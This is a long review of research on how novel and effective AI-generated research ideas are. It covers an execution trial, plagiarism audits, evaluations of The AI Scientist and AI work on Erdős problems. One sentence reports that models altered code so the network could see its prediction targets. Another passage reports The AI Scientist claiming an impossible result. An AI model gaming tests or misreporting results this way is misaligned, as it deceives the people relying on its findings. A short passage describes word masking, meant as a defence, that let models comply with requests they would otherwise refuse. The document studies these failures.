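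The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas' early advantage was misleading, but much weaker evidence that human ideas were better. For novelty, a rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% range from an AI lead of about 0.5 points to a human lead of about 0.8, so the data can't rule out that AI ideas kept half of their original lead.

Neither group scored well in absolute terms. On the review form, an overall score of 4 means "OK but not good enough", and a 6 means just above the threshold for a major conference. Several participants still turned their projects into submissions, and at least two of the three that Si and colleagues cite came from human ideas.

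### One AI idea, from proposal to reviews

"Differential Confidence Mapping" is one of eight projects the team picked at random to publish in full. It addresses the fact that language models often sound sure of wrong answers. The agent proposed writing easier and harder variants of many questions and asking the model which question in each pair it was more confident about. These comparisons would form a map of the model's confidence, which could then be used to correct its stated confidence on new questions. The 2024 reviewers gave the proposal 6.0 for novelty, 6.0 for excitement, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

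The participant built it largely as described. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the variants, and GPT-4o compared them. The participant then tested the method against two standard ones, temperature scaling and an ensemble method. Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence scores with a simple fitted curve. In the ensemble method, the same question is asked several times, and the level of agreement among the answers is used as the confidence.

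The table shows the results at the new method's best setting. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so lower is better. The selective score measures how well a method picks the questions the model should answer, so higher is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Selective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 81.4% | 0.004 | 0.5 |
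| Ensemble | 81.8% | 0.019 | 0.7 |
| Differential Confidence Mapping | 81.4% | 0.006 | 0.8 |

The elaborate map did not improve accuracy, and its calibration error was slightly higher than a simple curve's. It had the best selective score, but that advantage depended on tuning, and at a nearby setting it scored 0.6, below the ensemble. The paper nevertheless claims state-of-the-art selective performance in its conclusion.

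Reviewers of the finished project gave it 3.5 for excitement, 2.3 for effectiveness and an overall score of 2.3, which is between a strong and a clear rejection. But its novelty score rose slightly, to 6.3.

The execution may partly explain the weak result. The agent didn't specify the crucial step, suggesting only that the researcher "develop a method" for using the map on new questions. The participant had to supply a formula, and the one chosen looks odd because it subtracts the most confidence from questions closest to those already on the map. A later fitting step may compensate for this, but a different formula might have produced better results. A weak result is therefore evidence against one version of the idea, and when a proposal is vague, the person who carries it out determines more of that version.

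### Why did the AI ideas fall further?

Changes made during execution are an obvious possible explanation for the result. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to experimental details according to Si and colleagues. They changed evaluation measures more often for AI ideas (13 changes across 24 ideas, compared with five across 19 human ideas) and also made more dataset changes. At least one dataset change was unavoidable because the AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist, and repairs like that should have helped the AI ideas.

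Participants replaced planned evaluation by people, such as native speakers or experts, with automatic scoring in six AI proposals to save time and money, which could have hurt those proposals. They made no such change to the proposals written by people. For "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", a 2024 reviewer had thought the analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution. The participant used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the outputs had improved.

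When Si and colleagues removed these six ideas, the scores of the remaining AI ideas fell slightly further than those of the full set had, by 1.11 points for novelty and 2.01 overall. So the lost evaluations can't explain the result, but they show that reviewers can credit a plan for work that nobody is likely to fund.

A second concern is that dropouts may have biased the result. The team recruited 66 people, and 23 of them did not complete the task. One stopped because the idea was too vague, and the others gave personal reasons. The paper does not break down the dropouts by type of idea. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but not necessarily after about a third of the people have left. If people tended to abandon unpromising projects, and more of those were AI ideas, the completed AI projects would be better than average and the trial would understate the fall. The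 bias could also run the other way, and nobody can tell which without the breakdown.

Participants assigned AI ideas had published a median of 11 papers, compared with 5 for those assigned human ideas, and were more familiar with their topics, which should have favoured the AI ideas. They spent an average of 19 fewer hours on the work, which might have had the opposite effect, although the two groups' scores for code quality and faithfulness were almost the same.

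Harsher reviewers probably don't explain the fall in the AI ideas' scores. They would have lowered the human ideas' scores too, but those were almost unchanged for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The team also recruited the reviewers from a similar population, and the names in the acknowledgements suggest that about a third had also reviewed in 2024.

A change in standards is a more plausible explanation. Reviewers of a proposal often assume that it will work. One said in 2024 that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of finished projects could see whether there were improvements. They almost always discussed performance, and they paid far more attention than the proposal reviewers to weak baselines, unsuitable measures and high computing costs.

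The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 points even though their other scores barely changed. This suggests that reviewers judged whole papers more strictly than proposals, and it gives a rough estimate of the effect. The AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.35 points more than that. Stricter standards can explain the extra fall only if the AI ideas had more weaknesses that a proposal could hide. That is close to the explanation Si and colleagues prefer, and it counts against both the ideas and the original ratings.

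Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency of anything that scores unusually high on a noisy test to score lower the next time. But an AI ranker and the first author selected the agent's proposals before any reviewer scored them, so selection by itself did not favour proposals that happened to get generous reviewers.

Chance could still have affected the results when the team drew 43 ideas from the larger pool. The executed AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 in the full AI sets. The executed human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all human proposals. If both gaps were due to luck and disappeared, they would account for around 0.8 points of the 1.83-point extra fall in effectiveness. For novelty, the executed ideas were close to the averages of their pools, so the gaps would account for at most about 0.1 of the 1.04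 points. Regression to the mean could therefore inflate the effectiveness result considerably, but it explains little of the fall in novelty.

The selection process may also have favoured AI ideas that looked better than they were. This would happen if the ranker, in picking the best of hundreds of proposals, selected for the same superficial qualities that the reviewers liked. The human ideas did not go through such a filter. Executing a random sample of the agent's unranked proposals as well could have separated the effect of generating ideas with AI from the effect of choosing them this way, but the trial did not do this.

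### Why novelty fell when the method stayed the same

It makes sense for effectiveness scores to fall when an experiment gives poor results. A fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the results don't change whether the method was new before it was tested.

On the 2024 review form, existing work included papers that had appeared online before July 2024. The later form moved the date to December 2024 but referred to papers that had been "accepted and published". This added five months of research but could leave out recent preprints. The same rule applied to human ideas, and their novelty score did not change. The new date could therefore explain the fall in the AI ideas' score only if the extra papers overlapped mostly with AI ideas.

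Reviewers also had more information, because a finished paper describes the method in detail and usually discusses related work. This can reveal similarities to earlier work that a proposal does not mention. The average review took 20 minutes longer, which left more time to search for such work. If this is the main reason the novelty scores changed, the later scores are more accurate and the earlier ones were too high for the AI ideas.

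But the scores may have fallen simply because reviewers liked the papers less. The form defines novelty partly as bringing "fresh insights", and a method that fails may not seem to bring many. Across the projects, changes in novelty scores correlated at 0.81 with changes in the overall score and 0.74 with changes in excitement, but only 0.43 with changes in effectiveness. These correlations are consistent both with a general impression affecting every score and with reviewers finding earlier work and lowering their overall scores as a result.

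The eight randomly chosen examples show how uneven the changes were.

| Idea | Source | Novelty, before and after | Overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound system for unlearning | Human | 5.5, 6.0 | 4.5, 5.3 |
| Self-improving memory for mathematics | Human | 6.0, 5.6 | 4.0, 3.0 |
| Abstaining with multilingual knowledge | Human | 6.5, 4.4 | 6.5, 4.0 |
| Adaptive Contextual Pruning | AI | 6.0, 6.3 | 6.0, 5.0 |
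| Differential Confidence Mapping | AI | 6.0, 6.3 | 5.3, 2.3 |
| Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation | AI | 5.5, 5.3 | 5.0, 4.8 |
| Conceptual Pivot Prompting | AI | 6.0, 5.5 | 6.0, 4.0 |
| Adaptive Semantic Masking | AI | 6.0, 5.5 | 4.0, 4.5 |

The largest drop in novelty score here was for a human idea, which asks a model the same question in several languages and has it decline to answer if the answers disagree. The five AI ideas lost only 0.12 points on average, so the other 19 AI ideas must have lost about 1.3 points on average to produce the overall result. Without a record of which earlier papers reviewers found for those 19, we cannot tell how much of the drop reflects real precedents.

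Adaptive Semantic Masking also shows that an experiment can improve an idea. The agent proposed protecting language models by hiding suspicious words in a user's request. This worked on a weak model, but stronger models guessed the missing words and sometimes complied with requests they would otherwise have refused. The intended defence could therefore be used as an attack, and the overall score rose by half a point.

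### Replacing opinions with results

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the trial with human researchers. Cost is one likely reason, since the 43 completed projects and their reviews came to roughly $120,000 at the stated rates, excluding computing. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the trial can't show whether ideas from current models would hold up better.

Several 2026 studies cover parts of the same question. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave 11 reviewers summaries of 192 research documents, half of them AI proposals and half real papers from 2026. Reviewers answered questions about each document's quality and execution, and guessed whether it was a real paper or an AI proposal. However, the real papers had the benefit of finished research, which the AI proposals lacked.

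*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) examines economics papers that AI systems wrote from start to finish. It uses language models to score the idea and the execution separately, for these papers and for human ones. This can help distinguish a poor idea from a good one done badly. But AI systems also carried out the AI ideas, so the design lacks the trial's main strength, which was to give AI and human ideas to similar people.

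*The Alien Space of Science* uses one automated research pipeline for every idea. The researchers used it to try to turn ideas from four methods of generating ideas with AI, ten from each, into short research notes. An LLM judge compared the notes without being shown which method had produced them, and the researchers checked the judge against 50 human experts. This design makes it cheaper to compare such methods, but the study includes no human ideas.

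Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* and feed experimental results back to the model that proposes the ideas. Their system takes an idea in plain language, has a model write the code, runs the experiment and returns a score. They tried it on two problems. One was to improve a small model's accuracy in mathematics through further training, starting from GRPO, a standard method. The other was to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible.

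The system could carry out most ideas, but success depended on which model wrote the code. For the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when it implemented them itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. A good idea can therefore fail an automated test because the model implemented it badly, much as it might fail in a human trial because a participant chose the wrong formula.

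In the first round, the model proposed 50 or 80 ideas. In later rounds, it combined and varied ideas that had beaten the starting method, and also proposed new ones that differed from earlier attempts. With GPT-5 on the training-speed problem, this method clearly outperformed generating the same number of ideas without feedback.

| Problem | Starting method | Best after search | Best human result |
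|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from a Stanford course for the mathematics problem and a public leaderboard for training time. The search narrowly beat the best student on the mathematics problem but was far behind the leaderboard on training time. Its best mathematics result came from a simplified version of the standard training method with carefully tuned settings, which few reviewers would call highly novel.

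Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it proposes more high-scoring ideas. On the mathematics problem, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting failed experiments as zero. The best ideas did not improve. On the training-speed problem, the model increasingly repeated two simple changes, which rose from 51 of 128 ideas at the start to 119 of 128 at the end. Rewarding average success taught the model to favour safe ideas, but a research programme may need only one excellent idea.

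Experimental scores can mislead in other ways. During development, models several times changed the code so that the network could see the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to redesign the test to prevent this. A method that scores well on a small model may also fail on a larger one, and the study did not test larger models.

A successful experiment also doesn't show that an idea is new. Some of the models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, even though the models had not searched the literature. One idea was to reward a model for giving varied answers to the same question, much as a recent paper had done. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that AI could contribute to frontier research, but leave novelty outside the scope of their study. Their system gives a method the same score whether or not someone has already published it, so a person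 still has to search for earlier papers.

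## Audits in which experts searched for the source of AI-generated work

Gupta and Pruthi had 13 experts search for earlier papers that used the same methods as 50 AI-generated research documents. The earlier papers' authors checked the closest matches and confirmed that 12 of the documents (24%) either followed a published method step by step or borrowed a significant part of one, without credit. Most of the 50 documents came from a single agent, and the experts did not examine any human-written work for comparison.

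### How the audit worked

Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with their smaller version of the 2024 agent. The other 14 were examples that developers of AI research systems had published themselves: four proposals by Si and colleagues' agent and ten papers by The AI Scientist.

Twelve of the experts each received five of the new proposals in their own research areas and assessed the three closest to their expertise. Gupta, who was the thirteenth expert, and one of the twelve assessed the published examples. Each new proposal had only one assessor.

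The audit differed from the rating study mainly in its instructions. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and to look for the source, whereas searching for related work was optional in the rating study. The experts often spent more than an hour on one document, about twice as long as an average review in that study.

The experts scored the overlap on the researchers' five-point scale, where 4 and 5 count as plagiarism. When a document received a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier paper's authors and adjusted the score based on their judgment. The 24% includes only documents that still had a 4 or 5 after this step. It leaves out six documents because the earlier papers' authors did not reply.

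Gupta and Pruthi devised the scale themselves. When a peer reviewer asked how it related to earlier work on measuring plagiarism of ideas, they replied that they knew of no standard scale for research. They compared a score of 4 to "mosaic plagiarism", an existing term for piecing a work together from several sources.

### How many documents repeated published work

The table shows the confirmed cases in each group. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate, calculated with the Wilson formula, which suits small samples.

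| Documents | Number | Confirmed at 4 or 5 | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proposals | 36 | 7 | 19% | 10% to 35% |
| Published examples | 14 | 5 | 36% | 16% to 61% |
| All | 50 | 12 | 24% | 14% to 37% |

The published examples had the higher rate, but with so few documents the difference could easily be chance. The 19% for the new proposals is also the more reliable estimate, because Gupta had assessed ten of the 14 published examples during exploratory work and scored six of them at 4 or higher. At least one of those six was not confirmed, since only five of the 14 were, but the confirmed ones still count towards the 24%. Early findings like these tend to overstate a rate, because researchers are more likely to pursue a suspicion when their first checks support it.

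Those 36 proposals came from an agent that ranks its ideas and runs a novelty filter, so they resemble what a user of such a system would receive. If the true rate is 19%, someone who takes ten of these proposals should expect about two to repeat published work, and the chance that at least one does is about 88%. Searching for an hour or so per proposal seems like little work compared with the average of 94 hours that participants in the execution trial spent on each AI idea.

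The experts initially gave 24 of the 50 documents a score of 4 or 5, high enough to count as plagiarism. The earlier papers' authors upheld 12 of these scores and lowered six below 4, and nobody replied about the remaining six. Counting the six unanswered cases as plagiarism brings the total to 18 documents, or 36%. If source authors had upheld two-thirds of the unanswered cases, as they did where they replied, the total would be 16, or 32%.

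During peer review, Gupta and Pruthi reported that source authors had lowered the expert's score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2%. Those percentages fit 18 replies, with six reductions of one point and four of two or more. On that reading, four of the ten lowered scores only fell from 5 to 4 and still counted. Eight of the 12 confirmed documents ended with a score at least as high as the expert's.

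The headline figure depends heavily on the threshold. Gupta and Pruthi report in the published abstract that experts found partial overlap in another 32% of the documents. Together with the confirmed cases, that makes 56% with at least a decent similarity to earlier work. The experts judged only two documents (4%) completely original. But it would be a mistake to treat the 56% as a rate of copying, because a score of 3 describes a great deal of ordinary research, which usually adapts existing methods.

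Gupta and Pruthi also softened their description of the most serious cases. They called documents with a one-to-one match "directly copied" in the abstract they submitted for review, but "paraphrased" in the published one. "Paraphrased" fits the evidence better because the overlap is in the method, not the sentences, though it still suggests that the model had a particular text to reword.

### Comparing one proposal with its source

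"Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" is one of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues published in full. Like Differential Confidence Mapping, it is a way to estimate whether a model's answer is right. The agent proposed having the model solve a problem several times and measuring how well the solutions support one another.

The proposal illustrates this with a train travelling at 60 miles per hour for two and a half hours. The model multiplies speed by time in one attempt and adds up the distance hour by hour in two others. All three attempts give 150 miles, so the method assigns a "resonance score" of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05.

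Gupta and Pruthi matched this proposal to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues. The main steps correspond as follows.

| Step | Semantic Resonance proposal | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collect answers | Generates five solutions with varied prompts and settings | Generate several answers to the same question |
| Compare them | Has the model judge how far each pair of solutions agree and support each other | Measure how similar each pair of answers is |
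| Build a graph | Links the solutions in a "resonance graph" | Link the answers in a graph weighted by similarity |
| Estimate uncertainty | Calculates a "resonance score" from the graph's connectivity and centrality | Calculate uncertainty from properties of the graph |

The proposal then converts the resonance score into a probability with isotonic regression, a common way to fit such scores to past results. The physical metaphor of resonance makes the method's vocabulary unfamiliar, but a programmer following either description would write much the same program.

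The comparison step is the part of the proposal most likely to be new. Judging whether two chains of reasoning support each other is potentially richer than measuring whether two answers are similar. One of the 2024 reviewers made roughly this argument, calling the approach more general than existing work if it went beyond comparing final answers. However, the same reviewer complained that the agent's proposal did not explain how to make that judgment.

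In 2024, three reviewers each gave the proposal 6 out of 10 for novelty, just above the form's threshold for a new paper, and 6 overall, just above its threshold for a major conference. Two noticed a resemblance to self-consistency, a well-known method that samples several answers and takes the most common one. None named the paper by Lin and colleagues.

The third reviewer had evidently looked for precedents, writing, "I haven't seen (and couldn't find) any prior work" with exactly this idea. The reviewer singled out as unfamiliar the graph and the use of its properties to estimate uncertainty, which are the features that most closely match the 2023 paper. A qualified reviewer who searches in good faith can therefore miss a close precedent, and a novelty judgment isn't necessarily reliable because three reviewers gave matching scores.

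Running the planned experiments might not have exposed the problem either. They would compare the proposed method with three alternatives: the model's own probabilities, randomly switching off parts of the network, and disagreement among answers to different prompts. The graph-based method of Lin and colleagues is not included. Researchers who followed the plan could have found that the proposed method beat all three and reported an improvement that was already in the literature.

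### Objections to the search itself

In the paper's public peer reviews, one reviewer recommended revising and resubmitting it, while another considered it close to award level. It later won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference in natural language processing. The reviewers' objections are still useful for judging how far to rely on the 24% figure.

Two reviewers worried that experts told to presume plagiarism would find it even where there was none. Gupta and Pruthi compared the task to looking for bugs in software, where someone who assumes a program has bugs will find more of them, and others can then check whether they are real. They also argued that without this instruction even experts overlook copied methods, as the earlier reviews had shown.

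The comparison with bugs justifies the search better than it justifies the scores. A programmer can usually run the code and watch it fail, but two careful readers may disagree about whether a proposal shares a "significant part" of a method. The source authors lowered more than half of the scores on which they gave an opinion, which suggests that this concern was justified. They also rejected a third of the accusations, even though they had some incentive to claim that others had copied them and someone else had already raised the suspicion. This suggests that the checking stage worked.

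One of the two reviewers who worried about bias also suggested including proposals already known to be original, which would have shown how often a suspicious expert wrongly flags a new idea. Gupta and Pruthi welcomed the suggestion and offered to publish the two documents that their experts had scored as completely novel. This doesn't really meet the request, because nobody knows how many of the other documents should also have been scored as novel, so the error rate can't be calculated.

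Letting experts choose three proposals out of five may also have biased the result. An expert might have picked proposals that already seemed familiar, which would raise the rate. If each of the 12 experts saw a different set of five, they left 24 proposals unread. In the extreme case that none of those repeated earlier work, the rate would be 7 in 60, or about 12%. The true effect is probably much smaller. Gupta and Pruthi allowed the choice because natural language processing has many specialised subfields, and experts are likely to miss sources in subfields they don't know.

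Only one expert assessed each new proposal, so the sources found depended largely on that person's reading. A reviewer asked for two or three independent assessments per proposal because the frequent score changes suggested that single assessments were unreliable. Gupta and Pruthi agreed that more assessors would mean fewer corrections, but they also expected them to find more cases, so they describe 24% as a lower bound.

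Calling the 24% a lower bound is reasonable with respect to missed sources. An expert cannot find every relevant paper in an hour, and the researchers counted six unanswered accusations as unfounded. The source authors also reviewed only documents that an expert had already flagged, so the second stage could remove false accusations but not add missed ones. But other errors could have inflated the figure, because each source author judged the overlap with one of their own papers, and another specialist might have considered the shared elements common knowledge in the field. The 24% is a lower bound only if such mistakes were rare.

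The result is narrower than the paper's title implies. Of the 50 documents, 40 came from versions of one agent, all built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gupta and Pruthi said they could not afford to audit more systems and chose this one because it used common prompting methods and had already received the most thorough human evaluation. One reviewer suggested that an agent that retrieves papers before writing ideas might naturally stay close to them. Gupta and Pruthi replied that nearly all such systems retrieve papers and that this one explicitly tells the model not to copy or build on them.

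Their reply defends the choice of agent well, but it doesn't justify applying the 24% to other systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and current models are much stronger. A more capable model might be better at recognising that an idea is already known, or better at disguising a familiar method. The audit provides no evidence for either possibility.

### How often do people do the same?

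The most serious limitation is the lack of a human comparison. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge in a set of slides that the experts looked only at AI-generated work. A rate of 24% would mean something quite different if the same experts, with the same instructions, had traced 20% of human proposals to earlier papers.

After a reviewer raised this objection, Gupta and Pruthi used old peer reviews as a substitute. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet extract any complaints that a paper repeated earlier work from PeerRead, a public collection of papers and their reviews. The model could assign a 4 or 5 only if a human reviewer had named specific earlier papers, and it was not asked to judge the papers itself.

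| Conference | Papers with a 4 or 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2017 | 22 of 349 | 6.3% |
| CoNLL 2016 | 1 of 19 | 5.3% |
| NeurIPS 2017 | 9 of 499 | 1.8% |
| ACL 2017 | 1 of 123 | 0.8% |

Eight of the ICLR papers received the only scores of 5. Across all four conferences, this amounts to about 33 of 990 papers, or 3.3%. The rate for the AI documents is about seven times as high. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that human authors plagiarise significantly less often.

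But the two rates come from very different procedures. The conference reviewers judged whole papers, including their experiments and writing, and were not told to presume plagiarism. The experts who assessed the AI documents did little except look for sources. The substitute therefore measures how often ordinary reviewers report a close match, which could be far less often than a determined search would find one.

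The substitute's method, in which a model extracts complaints from reviews, would almost certainly have cleared the Semantic Resonance proposal. The proposal's three reviewers mentioned a few related methods, but none said that it repeated one, and all three considered it reasonably novel. If ordinary reviews miss repetition of earlier work in AI proposals like this one, they presumably miss it in some human papers too.

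The documents also differ because the conference submissions were finished papers with a section for citing related research, which the agent's template lacks. Their authors had probably spent months on the work and knew that specialists would read it. A human author can adapt an old method and cite it without doing anything wrong, but an AI proposal with the same method receives a score of 4 or 5.

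The 49 researchers who wrote ideas for the 2024 rating study are a much better comparison group, because they used the same template as the agent and worked on the same topics. At least some of their ideas had close precedents. One of the human proposals published in full suggests giving a language model longer passages of context to improve its translations into less common languages. One reviewer gave it a 1 for novelty and linked to several existing papers, while another knew of no paper with exactly this strategy and gave it a 5.

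A fair test would mix those human proposals with the agent's, hide their origins, and give all of them to experts with the same instruction to look for a source. With 49 proposals in each group, the test would reliably detect only a large difference, such as 24% against 3%, and would probably miss one such as 24% against 15%. It would still show whether the large gap in the substitute comparison remains when experts search for sources the same way in both groups.

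Gupta and Pruthi also argue that their finding would matter even if people repeated earlier work just as often, because LLMs make such documents much easier to produce and could overwhelm peer review. That concern is sensible, and it depends on the number of copied papers, whether or not AI copies at a higher rate than people. Likewise, someone deciding whether to fund a batch of AI proposals needs to know how many of them are already in print. The human rate matters for claims that AI ideas are more or less original than people's.

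### Source searches for other AI-generated work

Some developers accept that their systems repeat known ideas but don't estimate how often. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the *Nature* paper on The AI Scientist, acknowledges that some of the system's ideas may reinvent earlier ones and calls for search tools that can detect this more reliably. It also describes a case in which the system had an idea before a human team published well-received work on it. Critics and developers have argued publicly about the originality of the system's papers, so an independent search that counted reinvented ideas would be useful.

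Developers seldom explain how they checked for novelty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found that developers disclosed their method for only 38% of 24 systems, while for 88% they stated where people had been involved. It recommends that developers name the literature they searched and have someone independent verify a sample of the results. It treats a check by the language model alone as weak evidence. By that standard, the audit of the 50 documents is still unusually thorough.

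Saraogi and colleagues expect multistage workflows to copy less because the extra steps push a model away from the most obvious ideas. They relied on experts' ratings and recommend that future work compare proposals with published papers.

In a 2026 audit, Liu and colleagues searched by hand for precedents for 60 AI-generated ideas. They drew 45 from a set of 400 ideas that later papers carried out. An automated sorter had matched the other 15 to existing work. For each idea, one annotator read 20 abstracts from a fixed pool of papers and decided whether any single paper did substantially the same thing.

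The annotators judged that 17 of the 45 later-realised ideas (38%) had already been done, as had nine of the 15 that the sorter had matched. The researchers had deliberately included among the 45 ideas 20 that automated checks had flagged as suspicious. After correcting for this, they estimate that 40% of the full 400 ideas were not new relative to the pool, so the selection doesn't explain the high rate.

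This figure is higher than the 24% from the earlier audit, but the two are not directly comparable. The annotators read abstracts, which often leave out the technical detail that distinguishes two methods, and no source authors checked their decisions. Both could have produced false matches. The annotators may also have missed precedents, because they could not look beyond the 20 abstracts. The ideas were not a random sample of AI output either, because each resembled something researchers later considered worth publishing. Liu and colleagues describe the labelling as extremely strenuous and note that experts often disagree about such cases.

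In mathematics, experts can test more cleanly whether a result is new, because each problem has a fixed statement and they know exactly what to search for. Many recent searches concern the hundreds of open problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Volunteers keep a public register of AI work on these problems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, summarises it.

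By mid-2026, the register listed 57 problems on which an AI had worked without significant human help and for which nobody had identified comparable earlier literature. It listed another 24 for which someone found such literature only afterwards, so about 30% of these 81 problems had a precedent that was not known at the start. This share is close to the 24% in the audit, but probably by coincidence, since the register collects very different contributions and is not a sample from one system. The register also records the earlier literature once someone finds it, so the community corrected these rediscoveries.

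Even problems officially listed as open may already have been solved. According to *From Solvers to Research*, researchers used AI to screen 700 Erdős conjectures labelled as open, and human experts then evaluated the promising results. They classified 13 of the conjectures as addressed. The AI had found apparently new solutions to five, but the other eight already had solutions in the literature. A system that relied on the "open" label could have reported all 13 as discoveries.

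A search that finds no earlier solution is also informative, especially if the searcher has a good record. After the AI system Aristotle produced a machine-checkable proof for Erdős Problem 728, a forum participant known as KoishiChan looked for an earlier solution and found none, despite having often found one for other problems that AI had supposedly been the first to solve. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore describes it as the first Erdős problem that an AI is recognised as having solved on its own with no known precedent, but notes that no search can rule out an overlooked paper.

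## Reported cases of AI work that repeated known results

In January 2025, the researcher Byeongjun Park learned that a paper by The AI Scientist used a method from his work. The journalist Ananya reported the case that August in a *Nature* news feature, *What counts as plagiarism?* Park thought the method in the AI-written paper closely resembled his, but not closely enough to call it plagiarism.

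Park's description could fit either a 3 or a 4 on the scale Gupta and Pruthi used in their audit, but only a 4 would have counted towards their 24% plagiarism figure.

The AI Scientist team disputed the accusations, arguing that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. This objection is reasonable, since the audit included no human papers for comparison. But it mainly concerns blame, because a paper that presents a published method as new misleads its readers even if many other papers do the same.

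### Twelve ideas, all labelled novel

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested The AI Scientist's novelty check. They ran the first version of the system on OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products.

The AI Scientist needs example ideas to start from, and the researchers supplied two that they knew were not new. One was to adjust the learning rate, the size of the steps a model takes during training. The other was e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data. The system then added ten ideas of its own, searched the literature and labelled all 12 as novel, although it had occasionally rejected an idea in earlier tests.

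At least two of the system's own ideas were also well established: micro-batching, which processes training data in small groups, and hybrid matrix factorisation, a technique for making recommendations. Some others were only partly new. For example, the system proposed applying pruning, a standard way to shrink a model, to the particular algorithm in the experiment.

The mistake about e-fold cross-validation is the most revealing because earlier papers used the same name for the method and were available on Semantic Scholar, where the system searches. Unlike the "Semantic Resonance" proposal, this idea used no unfamiliar vocabulary that could hide its source. The system then wrote a manuscript that cited none of the earlier papers.

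The manuscript was also wrong about the method. The AI Scientist planned to test four settings but used the same one each time, and it did not rerun the standard method for comparison. It still reported that e-fold cross-validation performed better than the standard method. Beel and colleagues point out that this is impossible by design, because e-fold cross-validation can only save energy. Checking the existing papers could have corrected this error and shown whom to credit.

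The evaluation is better evidence about the novelty check than about how often the system generates known ideas. Of the four ideas that Beel and colleagues identify as known, two came from the researchers. The other two, micro-batching and hybrid matrix factorisation, never became papers because the system could not get the code to run. The evaluation also covered only one topic and used a model from 2024.

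### Erdős problems with answers already in print

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Futurism's *Do the Math*, Bloom objected that the model had only found existing papers with the solutions. Weil's post has since been deleted.

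*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a paper that OpenAI helped to write, describes the work more accurately. GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and published partial progress on ten more. This was useful because the site listed many problems as open (685 of 1,105 at the end of that month), and solutions to such problems are often scattered across obscure sources. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a solution and didn't find one.

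Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a case in which the AI produced its own proof of a known result. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem an LLM had solved fully autonomously before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

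Barreto admitted the mistake and wrote that he had now fallen for this twice, which he called "quite gut-wrenching." He asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

Google DeepMind already knew about the 1977 solution, because its own system had found it earlier that month. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe that project in full in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, and *From Solvers to Research* summarises it. The team ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. An automated checker passed 212 of its answers as potentially correct, and human mathematicians could grade 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically valid but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. The remaining 13 correctly answered the intended problem.

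| What happened | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found the first known solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| The agent found the first known solution to one part | 654, 1040 | 2 |
| The agent solved the problem, and people then found an earlier solution | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| The agent found a solution in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

The agent worked out its own answers to eight of these problems, but half of those answers turned out to be in print already. This took a long time to establish. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions. The count fell as they searched for existing solutions, again when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after they published. *From Solvers to Research* gives the count as five, and the revised paper gives four. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. The team found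 it harder to check whether a solution already existed than whether it was correct, and a formal proof checker could not help because it tests only whether a proof is valid.

The earlier solutions were in unlikely places. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Scientific American credited Google's Gemini with finding that remark, but Feng and colleagues list the problem among those the agent solved before people found the precedent. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the AI found an existing solution or produced its own.

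Feng and colleagues read the agent's reasoning logs on the four repeated problems to check that it had not taken the answers directly from the earlier papers. They acknowledge that the model could still have absorbed a solution during training.

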